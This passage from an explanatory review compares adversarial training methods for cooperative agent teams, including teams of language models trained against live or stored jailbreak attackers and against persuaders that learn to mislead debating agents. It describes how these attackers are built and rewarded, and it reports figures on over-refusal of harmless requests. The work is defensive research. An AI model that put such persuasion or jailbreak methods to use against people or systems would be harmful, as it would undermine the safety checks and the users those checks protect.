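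Noise training was also the best preparation for noise in Hallway, where it reached success rates of 0.97 and 1.00, and it barely reduced clean performance. Training against one attacker cut the clean success rate from 1.00 to 0.52 in Hallway 6-6 and to 0.67 in Hallway 4-5-9. In Hallway 4-5-9, the team trained this way did better under attack than without one, seemingly because it compensated for an attack even when there was none.

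Training against a population of attackers did not reliably fix the problem on its own. Without the distance rule, it did worse than training against one attacker in Gold Panner and had a clean success rate of only 0.66 in Hallway 4-5-9. MA3C matched or beat every other method against the unseen attackers. In both versions of Gold Panner, it tied with training against one attacker, and the two methods' standard deviations are also identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

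### How far to trust the comparison

Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the results sometimes varied widely between runs. In Hallway 4-5-9, the team trained with one attacker had a mean clean success rate of 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Three runs at 1.00, one at 0.35 and one at 0 would produce these figures. Training with one attacker therefore seems to have worked in some runs and failed in others. A designer could detect a failed run by testing the team without attacks, and then train again, but this would take more computation.

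The wide spread also makes some differences uncertain. MA3C's lead of 0.10 over one attacker in Hallway 4-5-9 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Noise training's lead of 0.23 over one attacker on the first StarCraft map is more than 20 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The test attackers may have favoured MA3C because, although they were new to the teams, they came from the same procedure that had trained the MA3C team. Yuan and colleagues used MA3C to train a separate population of attackers, divided the training into five stages, and sampled four attackers from each. Attackers from a different training method might have narrowed MA3C's lead.

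Each score is also an average over the 20 test attackers, including some from early in training that were probably weak. A team could average 0.98 by winning every run against 19 attackers and only 60 per cent of its runs against the other. The test therefore measures how well a team copes with a range of attackers, while a real attacker would look for an attack that works.

Tests in Gold Panner suggest that the quality of the distance measure matters more than the number of attackers. Five attackers worked about as well as 20. MA3C's encoder is a transformer, which can give more weight to the decisive moments of an episode. When Yuan and colleagues replaced it with a simpler network that averages over all moments, success against the unseen attackers fell from 0.81 to 0.73 with four regions and from 0.76 to 0.70 with nine. The population without any distance rule had scored 0.68 and 0.71,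 so using the simpler network removed most of the benefit of the distance rule.

### When one attacker did help broadly

Training with DMAC's single attacker, which only closed channels, also helped teams against altered messages. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, when random messages replaced real ones, T2MAC teams completed 70 to 74 per cent of their runs after DMAC training, up from 32 to 44 per cent before it.

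One possible reason is that a closed channel leaves nothing to cancel. A team that loses a message has to get the information elsewhere, which also helps when the message is false. The paper's main comparison doesn't test this explanation. Its closest equivalent to closing channels at random is AME, whose agents learn to act on randomly chosen subsets of their messages. With AME, T2MAC teams completed 39 to 54 per cent of runs under random messages, well below the figures for DMAC. But AME also votes among subsets once deployed, so the gap doesn't show how much the attacker's learning contributed.

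### Breaking the links between agents

Yuan and colleagues compared several training methods but tested the teams mainly against one family of learned attackers. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues published a broader comparison in which teams trained on one kind of attack were also tested against several others. The agents in that study coordinate by watching one another instead of exchanging messages.

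The study's own interaction-breaking attack decides what to hide from each agent by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $Z$ is what is already known. Suppose a teammate moves left or right with equal probability. If an agent can always tell which way the teammate went from one number in its observation, the mutual information between that number and the move is 1 bit. If the teammate is out of sight, the mutual information is 0.

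The attack divides the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$. For each number $d$ in the observation of an agent $i$ in $G_1$, it adds up the information about what the agents in $G_2$ have just done:

$$\text{score}(i,d) = \sum_{j \in G_2} I\left(o^i_{d,t+1};\, a^j_t \mid a^i_t, \tau_t\right),$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action and $\tau_t$ the history so far. The attack then sets the highest-scoring numbers to zero. In one StarCraft example with a single agent in $G_1$ and seven in $G_2$, it hid 35 numbers, and these matched the parts of the observation that described the other seven agents.

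A second part of the attack sometimes replaces an agent's action with the one that has the least mutual information with the other group's actions. In the battles that Lee and colleagues examined, the replacement was usually a retreat. In MMM, the attack drove the medical unit, which heals the others, away from the wounded.

During training, the attack draws new groups for every episode and hides each group from the other. It uses estimates of mutual information to calculate what to hide, and updates them as the team changes. Once the team wins 80 per cent of its games, the attack also becomes more likely to replace actions. It is therefore adaptive, but it is not a learned attacker in the sense of a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

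### Training on one attack and facing another

All the teams began with the same pretraining and used QMIX, a standard method for training cooperative agents. Each team except an untreated control then trained under one kind of attack. The fixed perturbations were random observations and random actions. FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, changed the observation of one randomly chosen agent at each step.

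ATLA is the alternating method of Zhang and colleagues, applied here to teams. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker that adds limited noise to one randomly chosen agent's observation. ROMANCE trains a team against a population called EGA, whose attackers learn when to attack and then force an agent to take the action that agent estimates to be worst.

The Wolfpack attack comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It forces one agent into a harmful action, identifies the teammates whose behaviour would change most in response, and attacks them over the next few steps. To choose the moment, it predicts how the game will continue and estimates the total loss

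$$\Delta Q_t = \sum_{l=t}^{t+w}\left[Q(s_l, a_l) - Q(s_l, \tilde a_l)\right],$$

where $Q$ is the team's own estimate of its return, $a_l$ its intended actions, $\tilde a_l$ the actions under attack and $w$ the number of follow-up steps. Moments with a larger estimated loss are more likely to be chosen. Wolfpack needs a trained model to make these predictions, but it has no attack policy trained by reinforcement learning.

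The table gives the percentage of games each team won, averaged over six StarCraft maps. The random test disturbs both observations and actions, and the last column gives results with one randomly chosen agent removed from the team.

| Training attack | No attack | Random | FGSM | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One agent missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 72 | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 | 25 |
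| Random observations | 97 | 80 | 87 | 73 | 55 | 5 | 31 |
| Random actions | 97 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 60 | 5 | 33 |
| FGSM | 97 | 84 | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 | 33 |
| ATLA | 97 | 81 | 91 | 68 | 63 | 11 | 27 |
| ROMANCE (EGA) | 98 | 83 | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 | 40 |
| Wolfpack | 98 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 | 38 |
| Interaction-breaking | 99 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 | 80 |

Training against the ATLA attacker gave the team no general advantage over training against gradient attacks. On the random, EGA and Wolfpack tests, none of which matches either team's training, the ATLA team won 71 per cent of games on average and the FGSM team 72 per cent. Against EGA, which changes actions, the ATLA team did no better than a team with no adversarial training, while the team trained on random actions won 81 per cent. In that test, training on the part of the system under attack mattered more than training against a learned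 attacker.

ROMANCE's population of attackers mainly helped against EGA, its own kind of attack, where its team won 89 per cent of games. Its results under random disturbances and Wolfpack were close to ATLA's, and it did worse than ATLA against FGSM. The attackers in the population differ in when and whom they attack, but they all change actions, so a varied population can still leave out whole types of attack.

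Wolfpack training carried over much better, and the team won at least 85 per cent of games in every test except the last two. Without those two columns, the Wolfpack team averages 91 per cent and the team trained on interaction-breaking attacks averages 92. Including the interaction-breaking column changes the averages to 78 and 91. Most of the new method's lead in the overall average therefore comes from the attack it trained on.

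The missing-agent test is better evidence for interaction-breaking training, because no team had trained with an agent absent. The team trained on interaction-breaking attacks won 80 per cent of these games, twice as many as the next best. Its training was still similar to the test, since an agent that others can't see is partly missing to them. The similarity is especially close on three of the six maps, where the smaller group never had more than one agent.

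In a food-gathering game with ten agents, the ATLA team succeeded in 50 per cent of runs under the interaction-breaking attack, compared with 56 per cent for the team with no adversarial training and 76 per cent for the team trained on FGSM. Lee and colleagues trained the ATLA team against an attacker that, unlike AdapAM, could not choose its victim. A stronger learned attacker might have produced a more robust team, but in this comparison learning did not make up for a narrow attack. The study used ATLA only for training, so these results don't show how any of the teams would fare against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

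## Whether a live attacker beats stored attacks for teams of language models

Training against learned attackers usually made teams of small networks more robust than training with noise did. For teams of language models, the attacks are sentences, and the usual alternative to a learned attacker is training on a stored collection of harmful prompts or misleading arguments. A live attacker keeps learning while the team trains, so it can write new attacks when the old ones stop working.

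In October 2025, Pan and colleagues trained teams together with live attackers, using their AdvEvo-MARL method. A year later, in *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained the members of a debating team on a fixed set of attacks collected from a learned attacker. Both methods made teams much harder to mislead. How strongly each result supports its training method depends on what the team was compared with and which attacks it faced in the final test.

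### Training the attackers and the team together

Pan and colleagues wanted to protect teams against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to write harmful text it would normally refuse to produce. The attackers' supervised warm-up used roughly 4,000 examples. To build them, Pan and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets, rewrote them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a reasoning model write out the steps behind each rewrite. They then removed contradictory, vague and off-topic examples.

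Reinforcement learning then trained both sides in the same run. The attackers rewrote prompts from a seed pool, while the defenders tried to solve maths problems without producing anything harmful. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, a defender earned

$$R = \alpha s + \beta t,$$

where $s$ is 1 for safe output and −1 for unsafe output, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An attacker earned $-\alpha s$. In the first half of training $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5, and in the second half the two weights changed places. A team that refuses to do anything is safe but solves no problems, so it earns 0.5 at first and −0.5 later. The change of weights therefore discourages blanket refusal. It also means that, late in training, an unsafe but correct output earns more than a safe but wrong one.

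The defenders' safety reward depended on each agent's own response as well as the team's final output. Otherwise an agent that wrote something harmful would be rewarded whenever a teammate filtered it out.

To decide which behaviour to strengthen, reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with a baseline. Pan and colleagues used the average reward of the agent's group $G$, which contains either all the attackers or all the defenders:

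$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j \in G} r_j.$$

Suppose two defenders resist an attack and earn 1 each, while the third gives in and earns −1. The average is 1/3, so each resister gets an advantage $A_k$ of 2/3 and the third defender gets −4/3. Training makes the resisters' responses more likely and the third defender's response less likely.

Taken literally, the formula cancels any reward that the whole group shares. If all three defenders give in, each gets −1, the average is −1, and every advantage is zero, so the team learns nothing from its worst failure. The attackers would have the same problem, because their main reward depends on the team's final output and is the same for all of them. But their prompts did change during training, so the program probably averages over several episodes.

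### Results against stored prompts

The tests used teams of three agents, built on versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters. In a chain, each agent saw only the message from the agent before it. In a tree, two agents exchanged messages and a third summarized them. In a complete graph, every agent could write to every other.

Pan and colleagues compared their trained teams with untrained teams, teams whose members checked their own inputs, and teams with a separate guard agent that read all messages. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of cases in which the team's final output was harmful, for teams of 7-billion-parameter models in the complete graph. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

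| Attack | Untrained | Self-checking | Guard agent | AdvEvo-MARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered profile of one member | 33.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| False messages, AIME | 33.3 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| False messages, GPQA | 31.3 | 22.7 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| False messages, LiveCodeBench | 25.1 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Altered user instruction, AIME | 28.3 | 38.3 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Altered user instruction, GPQA | 29.3 | 33.8 | 16.6 | 11.1 |
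| Altered user instruction, LiveCodeBench | 34.9 | 29.7 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

Training clearly helped, but the guard agent was nearly as effective and did better in one row. With the smaller models, the guard agent sometimes outperformed training by a wider margin. When the attack altered the user's instruction on GPQA, the guarded team produced harmful output in 10.6 per cent of cases and the AdvEvo-MARL team in 17.7 per cent.

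The AIME results are too coarse to show which of the two defences is better. AIME has only 60 questions here, so one question moves a score by 1.67 points, and in both AIME rows the trained team beats the guard by one question. Some of the smaller team's AIME scores, such as 4 per cent, don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 60, although averaging over several runs could explain that.

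Pan and colleagues also measured contagion, the share of agents that behaved unsafely at any point in the conversation. Their table shows contagion of 50.4 per cent for the smaller team and 45.2 per cent for the larger one when false messages entered the complete graph during AIME questions, although they write that their models kept it below 35 per cent in every setting. The larger team's final output was harmful in only 3.3 per cent of those cases. Many agents therefore behaved unsafely along the way, but the team usually corrected itself before the end. That may be good enough for a team that only answers questions, but an agent that can send emails or run code could do harm before its teammates correct it.

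### How much the live attackers added

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the attackers' learning, because the untrained and guarded teams had no adversarial training. To isolate it, Pan and colleagues trained another team on a fixed pool of adversarial prompts. When the attack altered one member's profile, the team trained with live attackers had a 12 per cent lower attack success rate than the team trained on the fixed pool. When the attack put false messages between agents or altered the user's instruction, the rate was only marginally lower. Training with live attackers also improved performance on ordinary tasks by up to 4 per cent.

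In the altered-profile test, defenders trained together were again 12 per cent more robust than defenders trained individually. Some of AdvEvo-MARL's success therefore comes from joint training, which a designer could also use with stored attacks.

The final tests all used fixed attacks. The altered-profile test used its own questions, and the other two drew on a pool of 300 prompts from public collections. A small advantage for teams trained against a live attacker still favours that method, since teams trained on stored prompts should do relatively well against stored prompts. But the main argument for a live attacker is that it prepares a team for opponents who change their approach, and the tests included no such opponent.

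The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adaptation from that of variety. Pan and colleagues found that the live attackers' prompts became more diverse late in training, and suggested that this made the defenders more robust. If so, an equally diverse stored set might work just as well. A designer could test this by saving every prompt the live attackers write and training a new team on them. The new team would see the same variety of attacks, but the attacks would not adapt to its weaknesses.

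### Evolving prompts without training an attacker

An earlier method from the same group, *Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), falls between a live attacker and a stored set of attacks. It did not train the attackers with reinforcement learning, to avoid a conflict between the two sides' training objectives. Instead, it evolved a pool of attack prompts by changing prompts at random (mutation), combining parts of different prompts (crossover), trying the results on the team, and using the most successful ones to produce the next generation.

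The pool changes with the team because a prompt's success depends on the team's current defences. But no attacker learns why a prompt worked, so each new prompt is a random variation on an old one. The program can also discard attacks that would have been useful later. Suppose prompt A succeeds in six of ten trials and prompt B in one of ten, so the program discards B. If the team then learns to resist A completely, B would be the better attack, but it returns only if a random mutation recreates it. MA3C could lose useful attacks in a similar way when it removes its oldest attacker.

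The team was a chain of three agents: an analyst, a solver and a verifier. In each training episode, the program picked an agent at random and inserted an attack prompt into the responses of that agent and every later one. The defenders shared one set of weights. They earned a reward of 1 if the final response was safe and another 0.5 if it was correct, and lost reward if it was unsafe or wrong.

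On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, training cut the attack success rate from 69 to 48 per cent for a team of 1.5-billion-parameter models and from 76 to 68 per cent for a team of 3-billion-parameter models. On two other collections, the rate fell by 4 to 7 percentage points. The team of smaller models also solved 48 of 100 maths problems after training, up from 43.

The 1.5-billion-parameter team was safer than an untrained 7-billion-parameter team on two of the three collections even before training, though Pan and colleagues emphasize the comparison after training. On one of the two, MultiJail, attacks succeeded against the large team 44 per cent of the time, and training lowered the rate for the small team from 17 to 13 per cent. The Evo-MARL experiments show that training helped, but they do not include a team trained on an unchanging pool of attacks, so they do not show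 whether evolving the pool contributed.

### A persuader trained on a copy of the team

Ju and colleagues studied a different kind of harm, in which a legitimate member of a debating team tries to talk the others into a wrong answer. Three honest agents and the attacker discuss a multiple-choice question for three rounds, and then the honest agents submit their final answers. The attacker can see the honest agents' instructions and records of past debates, but not the agents' weights.

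The honest agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model. One of these agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible and to prefer answers that others argued for, so this team was probably easier to persuade than an ordinary team.

Ju and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the honest agents so that the attacker could practise against it. They used behaviour cloning on 138,336 responses from 11,528 debates. Some of these debates included an agent instructed to mislead the others, so the training data also included examples of how honest agents behave under attack.

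From the second round on, the stand-in's answer matched the recorded one in 82.7 per cent of cases. The real model, rerun on the same conversation, matched its own earlier answer in 84.7 per cent. The turns where an agent had changed its answer matter most for a persuader, which tries to cause such changes. On those turns, the stand-in matched the recorded answer in 65.5 per cent of cases and the real model in 67.6 per cent. A simpler model that read the agents' answers but not their arguments matched it in 46.1 per cent.

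The attacker then practised on simulated debates, with a reward for each round of

$$r_t = \Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t + r_{\text{end}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the average probability that the honest agents give to the wrong answer the attacker is promoting. If one message raises these probabilities from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the attacker receives 0.3. The term $r_{\text{end}}$, which applies only at the end of the debate, is 1 if most honest agents choose the promoted answer, −1 if most choose the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The reward also includes small penalties for clumsy or overlong messages.

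Ju and colleagues also used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Before reinforcement learning, they had the stand-in rank candidate messages by how far each would move the honest agents, then trained the attacker to favor the high-ranking ones. After reinforcement learning, they repeated this training with messages from debates against the real agents. In the final attack, the attacker also drafts eight messages each round and sends the one the stand-in ranks highest.

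The table gives the percentage of honest agents whose final answer was correct, averaged over 400 test questions and three runs.

| Attacker | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9 |
| Model with instructions to mislead | 61.0 |
| After the first preference optimization | 57.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45.4 |
| After the second preference optimization | 31.9 |
| Choosing among eight messages | 25.4 |

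Reinforcement learning lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and the second round of preference optimization lowered it by another 13.5. The persuader is therefore a learned attacker, but much of its strength comes from imitation, because the stand-in provided both the practice opponents and the rankings. P-RL, a persuader that another group had trained by reinforcement learning, was the strongest earlier attacker in the comparison and cut accuracy to 42.8 per cent.

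### Copying recorded attacks or learning new ones

A second experiment compared an attacker built by imitation with a learned one against the same team. It used the consensus game from the study by Sun, Liu and colleagues, where agents on a line try to gather at one point. Of the three honest agents, one was stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral. Without an attack, they agreed in 45.8 per cent of games.

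Ju and colleagues trained the imitation-built attacker on 5,645 recorded responses by malicious agents. They selected most of these from a larger set, keeping only responses after which the honest agents moved further apart, which suggested that the attacks had worked. The honest agents still agreed in 32.5 per cent of games against this attacker, almost the same as the 32.4 per cent against a model that was only instructed to prevent agreement. They agreed in 24.4 per cent of games against a fixed rule that always moved to the end of the line farthest from them, although the rule's advantage over the imitator could be due to chance.

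Further training the imitator with reinforcement learning then cut the rate to 14.0 per cent. The 18.5-point difference between the two attackers is more than four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The attacker began by copying successful attacks, but it became much more harmful only when it could try messages and see their effects.

Learning what to write also seems to have mattered. Another attacker used reinforcement learning only to choose its position on the line, and a separate model wrote a message to support each choice. The honest agents agreed in 23.2 per cent of games against this attacker. The trained attacker of Sun, Liu and colleagues also chose only positions, which may be why it did so little extra damage.

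These results support using learned attackers to find a team's weaknesses, but they don't yet show that training on a learned attacker's messages makes a team more robust than training on weaker attacks.

### Training debaters on a frozen attack set

Ju and colleagues first tried three defences that filter what each honest agent reads. W-MSR hides the dissenting answer with the least support. CP-WBFT hides agents that are less confident in their answers than the reader. SAC, which comes from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, has a language model score the replies and can hide a reply that scores below the reader's own. The table compares these filters with adversarial training, again by the percentage of correct final answers.

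| Defence | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| W-MSR | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| SAC | 68.3 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The training data came from debates in which an earlier version of the persuader had attacked the team. For each turn by an honest agent, Ju and colleagues looked up the answer the same agent gave in the same round of an attacker-free debate on the same question. They had the agent's model write at least four new replies to the attacked conversation. A reply was consistent if it gave the same answer as in the attacker-free debate, and swayed if it gave a different one.

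Suppose an agent answered B in the second round of the normal debate, and its four new replies under attack give D, D, B and D. The reply with B and one of the replies with D form a training pair. This produced 6,296 pairs, of which 5,652 went into training. For a conversation $h$ with consistent reply $y^+$ and swayed reply $y^-$, preference optimization reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid h)}\right]\right).$$

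Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Ju and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. Before training, the two models are the same, so both logarithms inside the brackets are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the consistent reply and halves that of the swayed one, the loss falls to 0.626.

The method never uses the correct answer. If the agent was wrong in the normal debate, the method trains it to be wrong under attack too. The defence can therefore restore the team's normal accuracy but is unlikely to raise it much further.

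The attack set stayed frozen, but the test attacker was the final persuader, which had trained for longer than the version that produced the set. Accuracy under attack rose from 25.4 to 68.8 per cent. The defence also worked against P-RL, raising accuracy from 42.8 to 68.1 per cent. P-RL came from a different base model and had trained on different questions, so the agents can't have learned only the quirks of one persuader.

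A team could also resist persuasion by ignoring everyone. The labels discourage this somewhat because they come from normal debates, where an answer that an agent corrected after hearing from honest teammates counts as consistent. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, so any loss of openness did no visible harm on these questions. But all the agents in a debate read the same question, so an agent that stops listening can still work out the answer, which the nearest robot in the corridors can't do. The debate results therefore don't show whether this kind of training would suit a team whose members hold different information.

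### The attacker that was missing from both studies

Ju and colleagues state that they did not retrain the persuader against any defence, including adversarial training. P-RL didn't train against the hardened team either. Both attackers had learned to persuade agents that lacked this defence, and may have relied on weaknesses that adversarial training removed. For example, the final persuader often claimed that the group had already agreed on the wrong answer. If the hardened agents ignored that claim, a new attacker trained against them would get no reward for making it, and reinforcement learning would push the attacker towards other tactics.

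Earlier results suggest this could make a large difference. The message filter of Xue and colleagues lost much of its benefit once the attacker trained again. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) gives a similar result for jailbreaks of a single language-model agent. A guard stopped nearly all fixed attacks, but the attacker succeeded in about one episode in three once it adapted. That guard did not change the agent itself, so the hardened debaters might hold up better, but only a test with a retrained attacker would show whether they do.

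Each of the two team studies used learned attackers at only one stage. The AdvEvo-MARL agents trained against attackers that kept learning, then were tested on stored prompts. The debaters trained on stored attacks, then faced the harder test of learned attackers that wrote new messages for every debate. The results can't be compared directly because one study counted harmful outputs and the other counted wrong answers, and they used different models and tasks.

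The debate study also lacks a team trained with a live persuader. The 68.8 per cent accuracy it reports is close to the team's normal accuracy, so training with a live persuader could hardly have improved on it in the same test. Any advantage would have to appear against a new attacker. A fair comparison would train one copy of the debating team on the frozen set and another with a live persuader, with equal computation, and then train a fresh persuader against each.

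### Frozen and live attackers for single agents

Studies of single language models come closer to this comparison. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using agent against an attacker that builds whole tasks, with malicious content in the user's request, the tool descriptions or the data the tools return. In one version the attacker learned along with the agent, and in another it was frozen after its supervised warm-up but kept writing new tasks. The agent saw fresh attacks in both versions, so the difference between them comes from the attacker's learning.

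On the Agent-SafetyBench safety test, the attack success rate was 49.1 per cent without training, 31.0 per cent after training with the frozen attacker, and 22.9 per cent after training with the live one. On a second test, of attacks through tools, the rates were 60.4, 38.6 and 32.9 per cent. Training with the frozen attacker produced most of the improvement, and using the live one lowered the rates by about 8 and 6 points more. Giving more weight to tasks on which the agent succeeded only sometimes lowered them further, to 17.8 and 31.3 per cent.

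*MAGIC*, by Wen, He and colleagues (2026), makes the answer less clear. Its attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past a single defending model, and the two take turns learning. The table compares the full method with a version whose attacker stayed frozen and a version with no attacker, which trained only on plain harmful requests. The first column gives the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests (lower is better), and the other two give the share of harmless requests that the model answered (higher is better).

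| Training | Disguised harmful requests | Harmless requests that look like attacks | Other harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Live attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

In this test, the live attacker left the model easier to attack than the frozen one did, but the model refused fewer harmless requests. A designer who looked only at the attack success rate would choose the frozen attacker, or no attacker at all, and get a less useful model. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports the opposite result for safety on the same collection of requests, WildJailbreak, with 65.5 per cent higher robustness than training with a static attacker. That method uses one model as both attacker and defender, so the effect of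 a live attacker may depend on how the two sides share their training.

Wang and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training, using 100 starting points that neither side had trained on. Against the original agent, the attacker succeeded in 55.8 per cent of cases after its warm-up and in 92.6 per cent at the end of training. The final attacker's success rate fell to 49.8 per cent against the fully trained agent it had trained with, but this was still nearly three times the rate that the attacks in Agent-SafetyBench achieved against that agent.

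## What each kind of training costs and how it fails

The comparisons so far have mostly left out how much computation each kind of training takes. A live attacker may not be worth using if it makes a team only slightly safer than stored attacks would but takes a hundred times as much computation. Computation is needed to build the attacks, run the team against them, update the networks, and play finished defences against finished attacks to see which work best. Training against attacks also lowers the team's performance whenever it works without an attacker.

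Fixed perturbations take little compute, and attackers built by imitation need little interaction with the real team. Other learned attackers have to interact with the team repeatedly, and those that train alongside it have to do so for as long as the team trains.

Frozen attack sets from a learned attacker take a lot of work to build but little to reuse. In the debate study, Ju and colleagues hardened the agents with only two passes over the stored pairs, but they first had to train the persuader that produced those pairs. A designer can't easily skip that step by using a model whose safety training has been removed. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several such models as attackers against GPT-4.1. These models succeeded on 11 to 55 per cent of harmful requests, while attackers trained for the job succeeded on 70 to 91 per cent.

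### Splitting up the attacker's job

MA3C gives each sender its own attacker, so each attacker chooses $(N-1)d$ numbers at each step, where $N$ is the number of agents and $d$ is the length of a message. A single attacker for all senders would have to choose $N(N-1)d$. With 10 agents and 8 numbers per message, each attacker chooses 72 numbers instead of 720. The reduction grows with the size of the team, and with 20 agents each attacker chooses 152 numbers instead of 3,040.

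*Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications* (2022) reports an early experiment with simulated radio-like channels in which cooperating attackers learned faster than a single attacker and reached higher rewards, especially when the senders used two channels. The single attacker could get stuck on a mediocre attack that no small change would improve. Training several attackers adds a difficulty, though, because each has to learn while its partners are changing too.

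### Filling in the payoff table

Besides training, methods that store old policies, such as R-MACRL by Xue and colleagues, need separate evaluation episodes to measure how well each defence performs against each attack. Suppose a designer starts with one policy on each side and adds one to each side in each of ten rounds. The final table of results has $11 \times 11 = 121$ cells, and filling it at 200 episodes per cell takes 24,200 episodes.

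Each round, the designer only has to fill in the table's new cells, but the number of new cells grows. The first round adds three, and going from ten policies a side to eleven adds 21, which take 4,200 episodes to fill.

Using fewer episodes per cell would save time but make the table less reliable. With 200 games per cell, the measured win rate of a team that wins half its games has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many games, or 96,800 for the whole table. That may be practical for small networks in a fast simulator, but it usually isn't for a team of language models that spends minutes on each task.

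### Debates and days of computing

Ju and colleagues give some of the clearest figures on how much contact with a team an attacker needs. They report that their persuader can work with about 3,000 recorded debates and needed 2,882 live ones for its final round of training. P-RL, which learned from its opponents without a stand-in, took about 52,000 live episodes. By these figures, the stand-in reduced live contact by a factor of 18, or by a factor of nearly 9 if the recorded debates are counted too.

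The comparison makes the stand-in look somewhat better than it should. Ju and colleagues trained the main persuader with a stand-in that had learned from 11,528 recorded debates. They later trained another stand-in on 3,000 debates. It predicted the agents' next answers almost equally well (82.5 against 82.7 per cent) and ranked the persuader's draft messages about as usefully. But they didn't repeat the persuader's reinforcement learning with it, so the figure of 3,000 is an extrapolation. P-RL also learned to persuade one listener at a time, and an episode with one listener takes less computation than a debate with three.

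Even with the stand-in, reinforcement learning took another 6,400 simulated debates, in which a 4-billion-parameter model played all three honest agents. For each message, the finished attack requires eight drafts and 24 predictions, one for each listener on each draft. A designer who used this persuader as a live training partner would have to run those predictions in every round of every debate.

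*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) reports running times for a different approach, which changes a team's design but not its models' weights. One language model proposes a design, which specifies the agents, their instructions and tools, and who may talk to whom. A second model then looks for the most harmful way to rewrite one agent's instructions. The first model receives the five strongest attacks and revises the design. The attacker adapts to each design, but it learns only from descriptions of earlier attacks in its prompt, so it is not a learned attacker in the sense used here.

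Each search tested 25 designs, with 25 attacks and ten normal runs per design, for a total of 875 runs. On two Nvidia H200 GPUs, a search took from 2 days and 1 hour for a travel-planning team to 4 days and 17 hours for a programming team. Fees for commercial models totaled $72.15 across all the experiments. The searches improved safety under the five strongest attacks. The starting designs scored between 1.5 and 3.2 on a five-point safety scale, depending on the task, and the final designs scored between 3.8 and 4.6.

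Dividing the total time by the number of runs gives about 3.4 minutes per run for travel planning and 7.8 for programming, including the time the two models took to generate designs and attacks. At 3.4 minutes each, P-RL's 52,000 episodes would take about four months if run one after another. Running many at once would take less time but cost just as much. This is a strong practical reason to use stand-ins and stored attacks when the team uses tools.

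Such estimates are difficult to make for other studies. Pan and colleagues describe AdvEvo-MARL's training in detail but don't report the hardware, running time or number of episodes. They found a small advantage for live attackers over a fixed pool, but it is unclear how much computation this took or whether the fixed pool would have caught up with the same amount.

### The cost when nobody attacks

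Whether a loss of clean performance is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. If a team succeeds with probability $c$ in normal runs and $a$ in attacked ones, and a share $q$ of runs are attacked, its average success rate is

$$(1-q)\,c + q\,a.$$

In the Hallway 6-6 results of Yuan and colleagues, the team trained on random noise had $c = 1.00$ and $a = 0.61$, and the MA3C team had $c = 0.94$ and $a = 0.91$. Their averages are equal at $q = 1/6$, so MA3C is the better choice only if attackers disrupt more than one run in six. The team trained against one learned attacker had $c = 0.52$ and $a = 0.63$, and it beats the noise-trained team only if attackers disrupt more than 96 per cent of runs. These thresholds are rough because results varied a lot between training runs. They also assume that a failure does equal harm whether or not an attacker caused it. If failures caused by attackers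 do far more harm, as they might for a bank, MA3C becomes the better choice at a much lower attack rate.

Defences that need no extra training can also add computation and reduce performance when there is no attack. In the consensus game, the SAC filter uses a language model to produce 12 reliability scores every round, and it cut the no-attack agreement rate from 45.8 to 25.1 per cent. CP-WBFT raised that rate to 71.5 per cent but gave no protection against the learned attacker.

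### Over-cautious defenders

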